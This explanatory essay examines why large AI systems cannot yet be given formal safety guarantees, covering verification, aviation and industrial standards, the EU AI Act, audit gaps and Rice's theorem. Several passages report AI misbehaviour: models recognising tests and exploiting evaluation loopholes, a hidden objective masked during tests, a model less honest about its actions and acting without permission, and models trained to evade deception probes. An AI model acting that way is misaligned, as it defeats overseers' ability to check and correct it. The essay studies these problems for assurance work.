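# Safety guarantees for AI systems: why current design practice cannot give them, and what can be proved

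## What a safety guarantee is and why AI systems lack one

A safety guarantee is a statement that a named property holds for every case within stated assumptions, together with an argument that other people can check. Structural engineers give such guarantees for bridges, and a few software teams give them for programs, the best known of which is the operating-system kernel seL4. Nobody can currently give one for the overall behaviour of a large AI system, such as the language models that answer questions in chatbots or operate computers for users. This is mostly because of how developers build these systems.

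### The four parts of a guarantee

Suppose a small program controls an electric heater. It receives a requested power setting, x, and must never pass on a setting below 0 or above 10. Three lines are enough:

```
if x < 0:   return 0
if x > 10:  return 10
return x
```

The *property* is that the returned setting lies between 0 and 10. The *assumptions* are that x is an ordinary number, that the computer executes the three lines as written, and that nothing else sends commands to the heater. The *cases covered* are all numbers x, of which there are infinitely many. The *checkable argument* is a proof:

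1. If x is below 0 or above 10, one of the two tests succeeds and the program returns 0 or 10, both of which lie in the range.
2. If neither test succeeds, x is at least 0 and at most 10, and the program returns x unchanged.

Nobody had to run the program to establish this, and the proof covers settings that no one will ever request.

Even a guarantee with a valid proof can fall short. Most computers store decimal numbers in a format that includes a special value, "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether this value is smaller or larger than 10 returns "false". If a broken sensor produces it, both of the program's tests fail and the program sends "not a number" to the heater. The proof doesn't cover this case because its second line assumes that x is an ordinary number. The property may also be the wrong one. A heater that runs at 10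 all night can overheat a small room, and the proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only the heater's settings. The property also doesn't require the heater to produce any heat, so a program that always returns 0 would satisfy it.

A *specification* is a precise statement, usually mathematical, of what a system must or must not do. Here it is "0 ≤ output ≤ 10". *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. A reader can do this by eye for three lines of code, but for thousands of lines people use a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean or Rocq that checks every step of a formal proof. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what people take it to mean: the checker, the mathematical model of the hardware, and the specification itself.

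A checker is a program that approves or rejects other programs. It is *sound* if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and *complete* if it approves every system that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Useful checkers often keep soundness and give up some completeness. For example, suppose a heater program returns x − x, where x is between 0 and 10. The result is always 0, which is within the permitted range. But a simple checker that tracks only the range of each quantity will calculate that the result could be anywhere from −10 to 10, and will reject the program because some of those values are not permitted. This false alarm wastes someone's time, but a mistaken approval would be worse, because nobody could then rely on any of the checker's approvals.

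### How other engineers obtain guarantees

A bridge is too complicated for a two-line proof, but engineers can argue that it is safe because of how they design it. Before drawing a steel rod that will hold up part of a footbridge, the engineer writes down the load it must carry, say 100 kilonewtons, about the weight of ten tonnes. She treats the bridge as an assembly of parts whose behaviour she knows. A rod with a cross-section of 1,000 square millimetres, in a steel that yields at 250 newtons per square millimetre, begins to stretch permanently at 250 kilonewtons. That is 2.5 times the required load, and the margin covers flaws in the steel and errors in her estimate. A barrier keeps lorries off the bridge so that the load stays within what she planned for. If the town later wants to hang a water pipe from the deck, someone recalculates the affected parts before work starts.

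The example uses five principles: specify before building, split the system into parts with known behaviour, keep margins based on known physics, limit the inputs, and control changes. Safety standards and laws require many of these. Together, the five principles produce a guarantee with the same four parts as the heater's. The rod will not yield (property), provided the steel is of the stated grade and the barrier stays up (assumptions), under any load up to 100 kilonewtons (cases), and another engineer can redo the calculation (argument).

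### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes each stage of making a general-purpose AI system.

Developers begin with an architecture, the fixed plan of the calculation. Most current models use one called the transformer. Numbers representing the input text pass through many layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between neurons has a strength called a weight. A mechanism called attention lets the model draw more heavily on some words of the input than on others. The architecture determines which calculations the computer performs, but what the model writes also depends on the weights, which are arbitrary before training.

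In the next stage, pre-training, developers collect and clean a huge amount of text from across the internet. The model receives a stretch of this text and predicts the next piece. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to be helpful.

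Post-training supplies that disposition. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens the tendencies behind rewarded outputs and weakens those behind penalised ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, filters that block harmful content, and access to the web. A model is called an agent if it can take actions, for example by calling software tools, rather than only produce text.

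An AI system has billions or trillions of weights instead of the heater program's three lines, and an algorithm set all of them. No one wrote a line such as "if the request is dangerous, refuse".

Developers can nonetheless read every weight in a language model, and its arithmetic is as definite as the heater's. Mathematically, the model is a program like any other, and people can prove some things about it. But nobody has a general method for using the weights to derive statements about the behaviour that users and regulators care about.

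### Why the principles do not carry over

The first problem is specification. Training requires a mathematical objective, but Bengio and colleagues point out that this objective often captures only part of what the developers intend. For example, predicting the next word only partly overlaps with giving people accurate, helpful information, so a model could predict perfectly and still do harm. The engineer's 100 kilonewtons, by contrast, is exactly what she wants from the rod. Because developers don't specify the desired behaviour precisely, they find out how a system behaves after they have built it. According to the 2026 report that Computer Weekly quotes, new capabilities and behaviours are often hard to predict "even for developers".

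The engineer could say what one rod does and work out from the parts what the whole does, but none of a neural network's many parts has a known function. In a language model, as Bengio and colleagues explain, many neurons jointly represent each piece of information, which makes it hard to isolate the ones responsible for a behaviour. Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, try to identify the parts' functions after training. Their techniques require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

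The rod's margin of 2.5 was meaningful because load is a quantity and steel responds to it gradually, so slightly more weight causes slightly more stretch. Nobody has a comparable scale for how far a model is from misbehaving. Rephrasing a harmful request, for instance in the past tense, hardly changes it for a human reader, but the *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which a model's safety training failed when users did this. Prompting in a language that is rare in the training data can have the same effect.

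The strength of steel is also known from testing, since laboratories arrived at the figure of 250 by pulling samples apart. Testing a model does not give the same assurance, partly because samples of one grade of steel behave alike, and physics explains how a result for one rod carries over to rods and loads that nobody tested. No comparable theory connects the prompts that testers tried with the ones they did not. Steel also behaves the same way in a testing machine as in use, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Still, learned behaviour is not in itself a bar to guarantees. If researchers found a good enough theory of how behaviour generalises, measurement could do for models part of what it does for steel.

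Language models also have no real equivalent of the barrier that keeps lorries off the bridge, because they accept any text. The heater program has infinitely many inputs, but its proof takes only two lines because the inputs fall into three groups and the program applies the same rule to every input in a group. Nobody knows a grouping like that for a language model, and there are too many inputs to check one by one. The maximum input length makes their number finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces gives 10<sup>500</sup> different inputs of only 100 pieces. Developers could restrict the inputs severely, but they would then lose most of what makes a general-purpose system useful. The problem is worse for agents, because much of what they read comes from web pages and files that strangers wrote.

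Controlling changes depends on knowing what each change affects. The engineer with the water pipe can leave most of her calculations as they are, but a developer who trains a model further may alter weights throughout the network, and no part of the old evidence is certain to still hold. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to give them a warm or empathetic tone. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice, although their scores on standard benchmarks stayed similar.

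A new version can also be less safe than the one before it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model adheres to what people want from it. According to the interview, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken and more inclined to continue without asking permission. Good results for the old model could not have ruled out this decline, which OpenAI found by testing the new one.

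All five principles still work for the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that decides which files an agent may open.

### Three claims that people confuse

In discussions of AI safety, people often conflate three claims of very different strength. We write φ(x) to mean that the model's response to input x has the desired property.

- *The model usually behaves well.* For inputs that arrive as they do in normal use, φ(x) holds with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is some small failure rate.
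- *Testers found no failure.* φ(x) held for every x in T, the finite set of inputs they tried.
- *Failure is impossible within stated limits.* φ(x) holds for every x in S, the set of all inputs within those limits.

Only the claim of impossibility is a guarantee. If it is true, tests inside S will find no failures and the failure rate for requests from S will be zero, but neither result proves that failure is impossible. If we delete the second line of the heater program, nothing checks for settings above 10. The program still behaves perfectly through a mild winter when nobody asks for more than 7, and a tester who tries a thousand values between −50 and 10 finds nothing wrong. But a request for 11 goes straight to the heater. Language models usually choose among likely continuations at random, so one good response to x does not even show that the model will respond well to the same x again.

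A low failure rate can be useful to know, but how useful depends on how many requests the system handles and who sends them. A service that fails once in 10,000 requests and handles ten million requests a day will fail about a thousand times a day. That rate also describes ordinary users, and an attacker who searches for inputs that fail can cause failures far more often.

Developers' published assessments mostly belong with the weaker claims. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of its model Claude Opus 5 as "very low". It reasoned that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model it had already given that rating, and that its evaluations had found no new concerning alignment properties. This judgement may well be sound, but it rests on tests and a comparison with another model, and it does not rule out failure in any defined set of cases.

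### What official reviewers and developers say about assurance

The broadest official statement comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues write that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds. For general-purpose AI, computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours or consistently complete tasks correctly. This does not rule out weaker kinds of evidence or future progress. The report is older than most of the models of 2026, but developers have since made similar, narrower admissions.

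Models of the class of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. In May 2026, the company stated that nobody, itself included, had developed "safeguards strong enough to prevent such models from being misused", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). The statement concerns misuse by people and does not cover what a model might do unprompted.

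OpenAI has addressed the second danger several times, beginning with guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. The guidelines refer to safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company acknowledged that the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes it hard for safety cases for AI models to be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not deployed models.

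On 18 November OpenAI said more directly of models in its research phase that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore relies heavily on security and on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment that restricts what it can reach). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that alignment becomes more important as models gain broader access in deployment. The company thus expects to depend more on alignment, which it cannot yet fully rely on, at the stage where a failure would reach more people, although it also counts on system-level controls there.

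Twelve days later, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. It warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Reliable monitoring is a weaker aim than a guarantee, since a monitor may notice a harmful act without preventing it. Developers must also define reliable monitoring before anyone can check for it. OpenAI suggested that they agree on common benchmarks, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

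## From principle to checkable property

Most documents on AI ethics state principles, such as that AI should be safe, robust and fair. Nobody can check a system against these principles until someone decides what would count as a breach. The heater's specification determines this for every setting, so 11 is a breach and 9 is not. Turning a principle into a checkable property like that takes several decisions, and people who agree on the principle often disagree about the decisions.

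### Principles without tests

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which were published after 2016. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm, which included safety (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

The documents had less in common than these counts suggest. Under transparency, some recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing how they use data, the system's limitations, or how much they invest in AI. A company that published its code but did not disclose how it used data would have satisfied some of these documents and breached others. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, whereas companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

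In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) compared AI development with medicine, because the AI documents resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and professional norms developed over centuries. Review committees, licensing boards and codes of conduct turn the principles into everyday practice, and the law holds doctors to account. AI developers had no equivalent of these. Mittelstadt also argued that words such as "fairness" are essentially contested, meaning that people can reasonably disagree about what they require, and that the disagreement stays hidden until someone translates the word into a requirement.

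Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for a loan, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay it. If fairness means treating equally creditworthy people alike, a perfect lending model approves those 60 and those 40. If fairness means equal approval rates, the bank might approve 50 from each group, but it must then refuse ten people in A who would have repaid and lend to ten in B who won't. An engineer can test for either requirement, but no model can approve exactly the people who would repay and also approve both groups at the same rate. The principle "be fair" doesn't specify which requirement to choose.

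Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements derived from it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that companies begin this work with internal audits that check a system against the company's declared principles before release, though the auditors would still have to decide what each principle meant.

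Some developers have since trained models to follow principles written in ordinary language, without making them precise, a method called Constitutional AI. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one such constitution with 58 principles. The constitution may well improve the model's behaviour, but its principles can conflict, and nobody can prove that the model complies with any of them.

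Other organisations have turned to management standards, the best known of which are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) notes that both specify the policies, processes and documentation that an organisation should maintain. A company can fall short of them by, for instance, keeping no record of its risk assessments. But neither document defines which outputs are acceptable, so nothing the company's AI system outputs can violate them.

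### How aviation and industry closed the gap

Aviation regulators also began with a vague principle, that aircraft should be safe, and they turned it into a number. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the allowance equally among them. Each may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours:

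10<sup>−6</sup> × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>

The figure of 100 was assumed for convenience rather than counted, but it gave engineers a target that a design could fail to meet. Engineers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

Less serious failures may occur more often. A failure's severity also determines how much work the software's developers must do under DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software.

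| Worst effect of the failure | Average rate allowed per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10<sup>−9</sup> | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10<sup>−7</sup> | B | 69 |
| Major | 10<sup>−5</sup> | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10<sup>−3</sup> | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | no limit | E | 0 |

Many of the objectives require developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Others specify how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground or its wheels are spinning. At level A, the tests must show that each of these two conditions can change the outcome while the other stays fixed. At level C, the tests need only run every statement in the program.

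Nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours for level A software. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and regulators accept the 71 objectives in place of a measurement. The belief that software that meets them is good enough for functions whose failure would be catastrophic rests on engineering judgement and the service record of such software.

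Industrial control uses a similar scheme. The standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems such as the one that stops a press when a worker reaches into it, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system in continuous use, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. Engineers choose a level according to the risk, and tables list the software techniques the standard recommends at that level. Formal methods, for example, receive its strongest recommendation only at level 4. From level 2 upwards, the standard advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

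These schemes depend on knowledge that AI developers lack. According to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), aviation and medical-device rules work partly because engineers know comparatively well how the equipment fails, and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which it operates.

### Standards for learned components

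DO-178C's methods give little assurance for a neural network. A single input runs nearly every line of the network's code, because the code performs mostly the same multiplications and additions each time. Tests can therefore cover every statement without revealing much about what the network has learned. Engineers also cannot trace the requirement "detect pedestrians" to a specific part of the network, because no particular weight implements it. Standards bodies and regulators have started to write guidance for such components.

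ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which covers AI in safety systems generally, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. A small decision tree that a person can read would probably fall into this class. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the properties they need. For Class III, nobody can yet identify such methods. A large language model whose free text controlled a dangerous machine would probably fall into this class. As a technical report, the document offers guidance and sets no requirements.

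ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) has manufacturers of road vehicles derive requirements for an AI component from a safety requirement for the whole vehicle. They also specify and check the training and test data, analyse what could cause wrong outputs, argue that the component is safe enough, and monitor it after release. For a pedestrian detector, this could produce a requirement to detect 99.9% of pedestrians within 40 metres in daylight. Engineers can test whether a detector meets that requirement, but the manufacturer has to choose the 99.9% figure and justify it.

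The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. Applicants define the conditions in which they will use the machine-learning component, such as altitude, weather and runway type. They then show that the data represent those conditions, and give a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the training data. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, not those that act largely on their own. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that keep learning in service. Today's language models fall outside it because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning.

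These documents mostly explain how a manufacturer should set and justify a target for a component with a narrow task and known operating conditions. None of them contains a figure for learned components comparable to one in a billion.

### Article 15 and the missing standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the accuracy and robustness of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, border control or critical infrastructure. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions must state each system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, include defences against attacks such as tampering with training data or supplying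 inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Part of Article 15 is already checkable. If the instructions for a hiring tool state that it classifies 90% of applicants correctly on a named test set, an inspector can repeat the test and find that the true figure is 82%. But the article doesn't specify whether 90% would be appropriate, or which errors and faults a robust system must withstand.

The EU intends to fill these gaps with harmonised standards, which European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission has requested standards for both accuracy and robustness.

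The first standard to reach this stage was EN 18286, which became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the provider's quality management system. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity the standard creates applies to Article 17, on quality management. A provider can therefore follow EN 18286 completely and gain no presumption that its system is accurate or robust enough for Article 15. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a consumer organisation describes the standard as translating legal requirements into practical processes that can be verified. Such processes are useful, but a provider can follow them and still produce an inaccurate system.

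Late standards have also delayed the law. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). In July 2026 the EU moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) reports. The amending law lists the late standards as one reason for the delay. The Act brings in its requirements for cars, aircraft and trains mainly through those sectors' existing laws.

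Developing a European standard takes six years on average. The Commission has proposed changes that would cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Even four years is long for AI, where a developer may release several models in one year. The process also matters because whoever writes these standards will largely decide what "appropriate" means. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent.

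### What evaluators must verify and what tests can show

Even a finished standard can help only with claims that someone can check. Seth and Sankarapu examined this problem in 17 laws, guidelines and similar instruments from 13 jurisdictions. For comparison, they also examined four other entries, including a vetoed Californian bill and AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks.

For each entry, they recorded what the text explicitly requires, what would have to be true of the model for the requirement to make sense, and what evidence the instrument accepts. They then judged how much access to the model this evidence requires. Their scale rises from sending the model questions, to reading its documentation and seeing some of its internal workings, to full access to weights and training data, and finally to access under state authority. They compared the access required (A) with the access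 that outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute routinely obtain (V). When V is lower than A, they call the difference an audit gap.

Every instrument had a gap for at least one type of claim. When Seth and Sankarapu changed the five most debatable entries in the instruments' favour, 17 of the 21 still did. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, did best because most of its claims are ones that tests can support, such as robustness to specified inputs. California's law SB-53 did badly. It requires developers to report on catastrophic risks but omits the outside safety assessment that the vetoed bill would have required.

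The size of the gap depends on the claim. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests, which examine only a model's outputs, sufficient to show that a model has a capability or that its bias stays within a stated bound, but insufficient to show that it has no hidden objective. A model with a hidden objective could behave well whenever it recognises a test. If it gives the same answers in every test as a model with no hidden objective, no analysis of those answers can tell the two apart.

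The argument about identical answers is stronger than the count of 21 because it does not depend on Seth and Sankarapu's coding. They checked only four entries against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their coding also departs from their own definition in places. SB-53 accepts evidence from tests and documents, which would imply a small gap or none, but they give it their worst rating because that evidence cannot support the law's claims about catastrophic risk. The argument about identical answers does assume that the model can recognise every relevant test, and better-disguised tests would make that harder.

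Seth and Sankarapu propose that evaluators also look inside the model. One of their tools is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. In an experiment they cite, such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a probe could give repeatable results without detecting the mechanism that matters, and that a developer could train a model to pass the probe. They therefore suggest combining several methods in a voluntary trial, and asking less of developers if the trial fails.

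Someone who needs a guarantee now can often choose a different property that is easier to check. For example, records can show whether an assistant sent a particular file to a particular address, while finding out whether it secretly wants to leak data would require understanding its internal workings. Accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 covers, are also mostly testable once someone sets the thresholds.

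### A worked example: privacy

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to read patients' records and send e-mails, and requires it to respect privacy. The table shows how this principle becomes a property that software can check.

| Statement | What this step lost |
|---|---|
| The assistant must respect privacy. | |
| It must not reveal personal information to anyone without a right to it. | Limits on what the clinic collects, how long it keeps the data and what the assistant infers from them |
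| It must not pass patients' records to anyone outside the clinic. | Protection from curious staff inside the clinic, and permission to send a record to a surgeon elsewhere who has a right to it |
| No record marked private reaches an outside address. | Protection for records that nobody remembered to mark |
| No e-mail from the assistant to an outside address contains 40 or more consecutive characters from a record marked private. | Protection from paraphrases, translations and images, from leaks through web forms, and from colleagues who forward an e-mail |

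The final property can be written as a formula. Let *m* be an e-mail that the assistant sends, *a* an address it goes to and *r* a record:

sends(*m*, *a*) and copies(*m*, *r*) and private(*r*) → inside(*a*)

The formula must hold for every e-mail *m*, address *a* and record *r*. copies(*m*, *r*) means that *m* contains at least 40 consecutive characters from *r*, and inside(*a*) means that *a* is on the clinic's list of internal addresses.

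If the assistant attaches a private record to an e-mail to an outside address, it breaks the rule, and two people who read the log will agree that it did. A runtime monitor, which checks each proposed action before it takes effect, could also use the rule to stop the e-mail.

But if the assistant writes "Her biopsy was positive" to a patient's employer, it satisfies the property and seriously violates her privacy. If it sends her record to the surgeon who will operate on her tomorrow, it violates the property, although most people would want it to send the record. An assistant that never sends any e-mail satisfies the property, like the heater program that always returns 0.

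The clinic can repair some of these losses. It could add the surgeon's hospital to the list of permitted addresses, treat every record as private unless someone marks it otherwise, and extend the rule to web forms. Paraphrases are harder, because deciding whether a sentence reveals something from a record requires judgement about meaning. The clinic could use another language model to make that judgement, but it would have no proof that the model was right.

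Each choice in the table also needs its own defence, as Mittelstadt argued. Patients can agree that the assistant should respect their privacy without agreeing that every employee may see their records. A guarantee for the last line is therefore useful only if its readers also see the list of losses.

### When software translates the rules

Writing such rules by hand takes expertise and time, so researchers have tried using language models to translate ordinary sentences into formal language. The translations often follow the formal language's grammar but don't mean the same thing as the original sentences.

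Dantas and colleagues report figures from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model reads a description of a planning problem and writes it in a formal language called PDDL, listing the objects involved, the starting situation and the goal. The benchmark's software checks whether the answer follows the rules of the language and whether it is equivalent to a known correct version. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without examples or extra training, wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its answers were correct. A grammar check alone would have accepted almost three wrong translations for every correct one. The best model with additional training for the task got 34.2% correct.

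GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. The benchmark also tests descriptions of planning problems rather than safety rules. Dantas and colleagues found a similar pattern in translations into temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events. Leading models produced valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often missed the intended meaning. They found no study that reported an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks.

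Such errors can be hard to see. Suppose the clinic wants this rule: "Send a private record outside only if the patient has agreed." If we write *t* for the time of sending and *s* for the time of the patient's agreement, there are two plausible translations:

- For every *t* at which the assistant sends the record, there is an *s* with *s* < *t* at which the patient agrees.
- For every *t* at which the assistant sends the record, there is an *s* at which the patient agrees.

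Both versions are well formed, but the one without *s* < *t* allows the assistant to send the record on Monday and obtain the patient's agreement on Thursday. A sound checker will approve this sequence because it satisfies the formula. The clinic will then have a valid proof of the wrong rule, and may be less careful than if it had no proof.

Some tools reduce the risk by asking the user about ambiguous phrases or by splitting a long requirement into simpler parts. According to Dantas and colleagues, neither technique guarantees that the translation preserves the meaning. No formal check can fully establish that the formula matches the intention, because the intention exists only in people's heads until someone writes it down. The clinic can invent a few short sequences of events, decide which ones the rule should forbid, and run the formula on them. The Monday and Thursday case would expose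 the missing condition, but only if someone thinks to include that case.

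## What no general checker can decide

The heater's limits and the clinic's e-mail rule are precise enough for software to check. But no tool can determine, for every program, including every AI system, whether it meets a specification of this kind. Alan Turing proved the underlying result in 1936, and in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended it to nearly every question about what programs do. Several papers since 2025 have applied these results to AI, and some claim more than they prove.

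### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as "never returns a setting above 10", not properties of its text, such as "is shorter than 100 lines". If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no checker can always finish and correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing showed that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program G that reads the text of a program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when it receives its own text as input. G runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When G receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of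 H's output, so no H can be right in every case.

Now suppose someone offers a perfect safety checker, C, for heater programs. C always finishes, and it answers "safe" exactly when a program never returns a setting outside the range from 0 to 10. Anyone who owned C could solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program W and any input i. The aim is to find out whether W stops on i.
2. Write a new heater program that ignores the requested setting and consists of two lines:

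```
run W on i
return 11
```

3. If W runs forever, the new program never reaches its second line. It returns no setting at all, so it never returns a forbidden one, and it is safe. If W stops, the new program returns 11 and is unsafe.
4. Give the new program to C without running it. The answer "safe" means that W runs forever, and "unsafe" means that it stops.

Turing showed that no program can answer this for every W and i, so C cannot exist. The argument works for other behavioural properties too. If a program that runs forever without producing output has the property, we replace "return 11" with the behaviour of some program that lacks it. If it lacks the property, we use the behaviour of a program that has it.

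In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction to argue that nobody can write a program that decides whether a superintelligent AI would harm people. The argument does not depend on the AI's intelligence, and *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, pointed out that its core was Rice's theorem.

### What follows for checkers

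No checker that can take any program as input is sound, complete and certain to finish. A general checker that always finishes must approve some unsafe programs or reject some safe ones.

Pérez-Acle (2026) explains in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that letting the checker run forever solves only part of the problem. A checker with unlimited time can eventually reject every unsafe program by running it on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, until a forbidden action appears. But no sound checker can eventually approve every safe program, because no finite record of good behaviour establishes that a program will never misbehave. For some requirements, such as that every request eventually receive an answer, waiting can confirm neither that a program complies, since the next request may go unanswered, nor that it fails, since the answer may still come.

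Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Its rulebook is finite, and every approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For each sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook does not approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. Approval would therefore lead to the forbidden action, so a sound rulebook never approves the program. The search then never succeeds, so the program never does anything forbidden. The program is also short, because it consists of the rulebook's checking code and a fixed addition. For four simple checkers that Pérez-Acle tried, the addition was under 950 characters.

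It helps to phrase requirements, where possible, as things a program must visibly do. "Publishes a signed record before acting" is easier to confirm than "never acts improperly", because a finite record is enough to check it.

### What does not follow

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but we can still prove something about a particular program, as the two-line proof for the heater shows.

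A checker can also be useful while rejecting some safe programs. For example, the Linux kernel accepts small extension programs through eBPF, whose verifier admits only those it can prove safe. In Pérez-Acle's terms, a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no unsafe ones, but the list may omit other safe programs. A heater company could approve only programs whose last step forces the result into the permitted range. This is easy to check, and a programmer whose safe program fails the check can add the step.

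For some individual programs, nobody yet knows whether they are safe. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and misbehaves if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. In any given sound proof system, some safe programs have no safety proof. Otherwise, a checker could search through all possible proofs and eventually approve every safe program and no unsafe one, which no checker can do.

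These difficulties arise because the programs can run for an unlimited time or accept unlimited inputs. A language model with frozen weights can instead be limited to reading at most 100 word pieces and writing at most 50. If it always picks the most likely next piece, the same input always produces the same reply. The specification is that no reply contains the password to the clinic's database. The model has about 10<sup>500</sup> possible inputs. Running it on all of them would settle the question, and if no reply contained the password, the complete record would be a proof. No theorem can show that such a proof is impossible. But it is impractical, because a computer that checked 10<sup>18</sup> inputs a second would need about 10<sup>482</sup> seconds, and the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old.

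### Systems designed to be checkable

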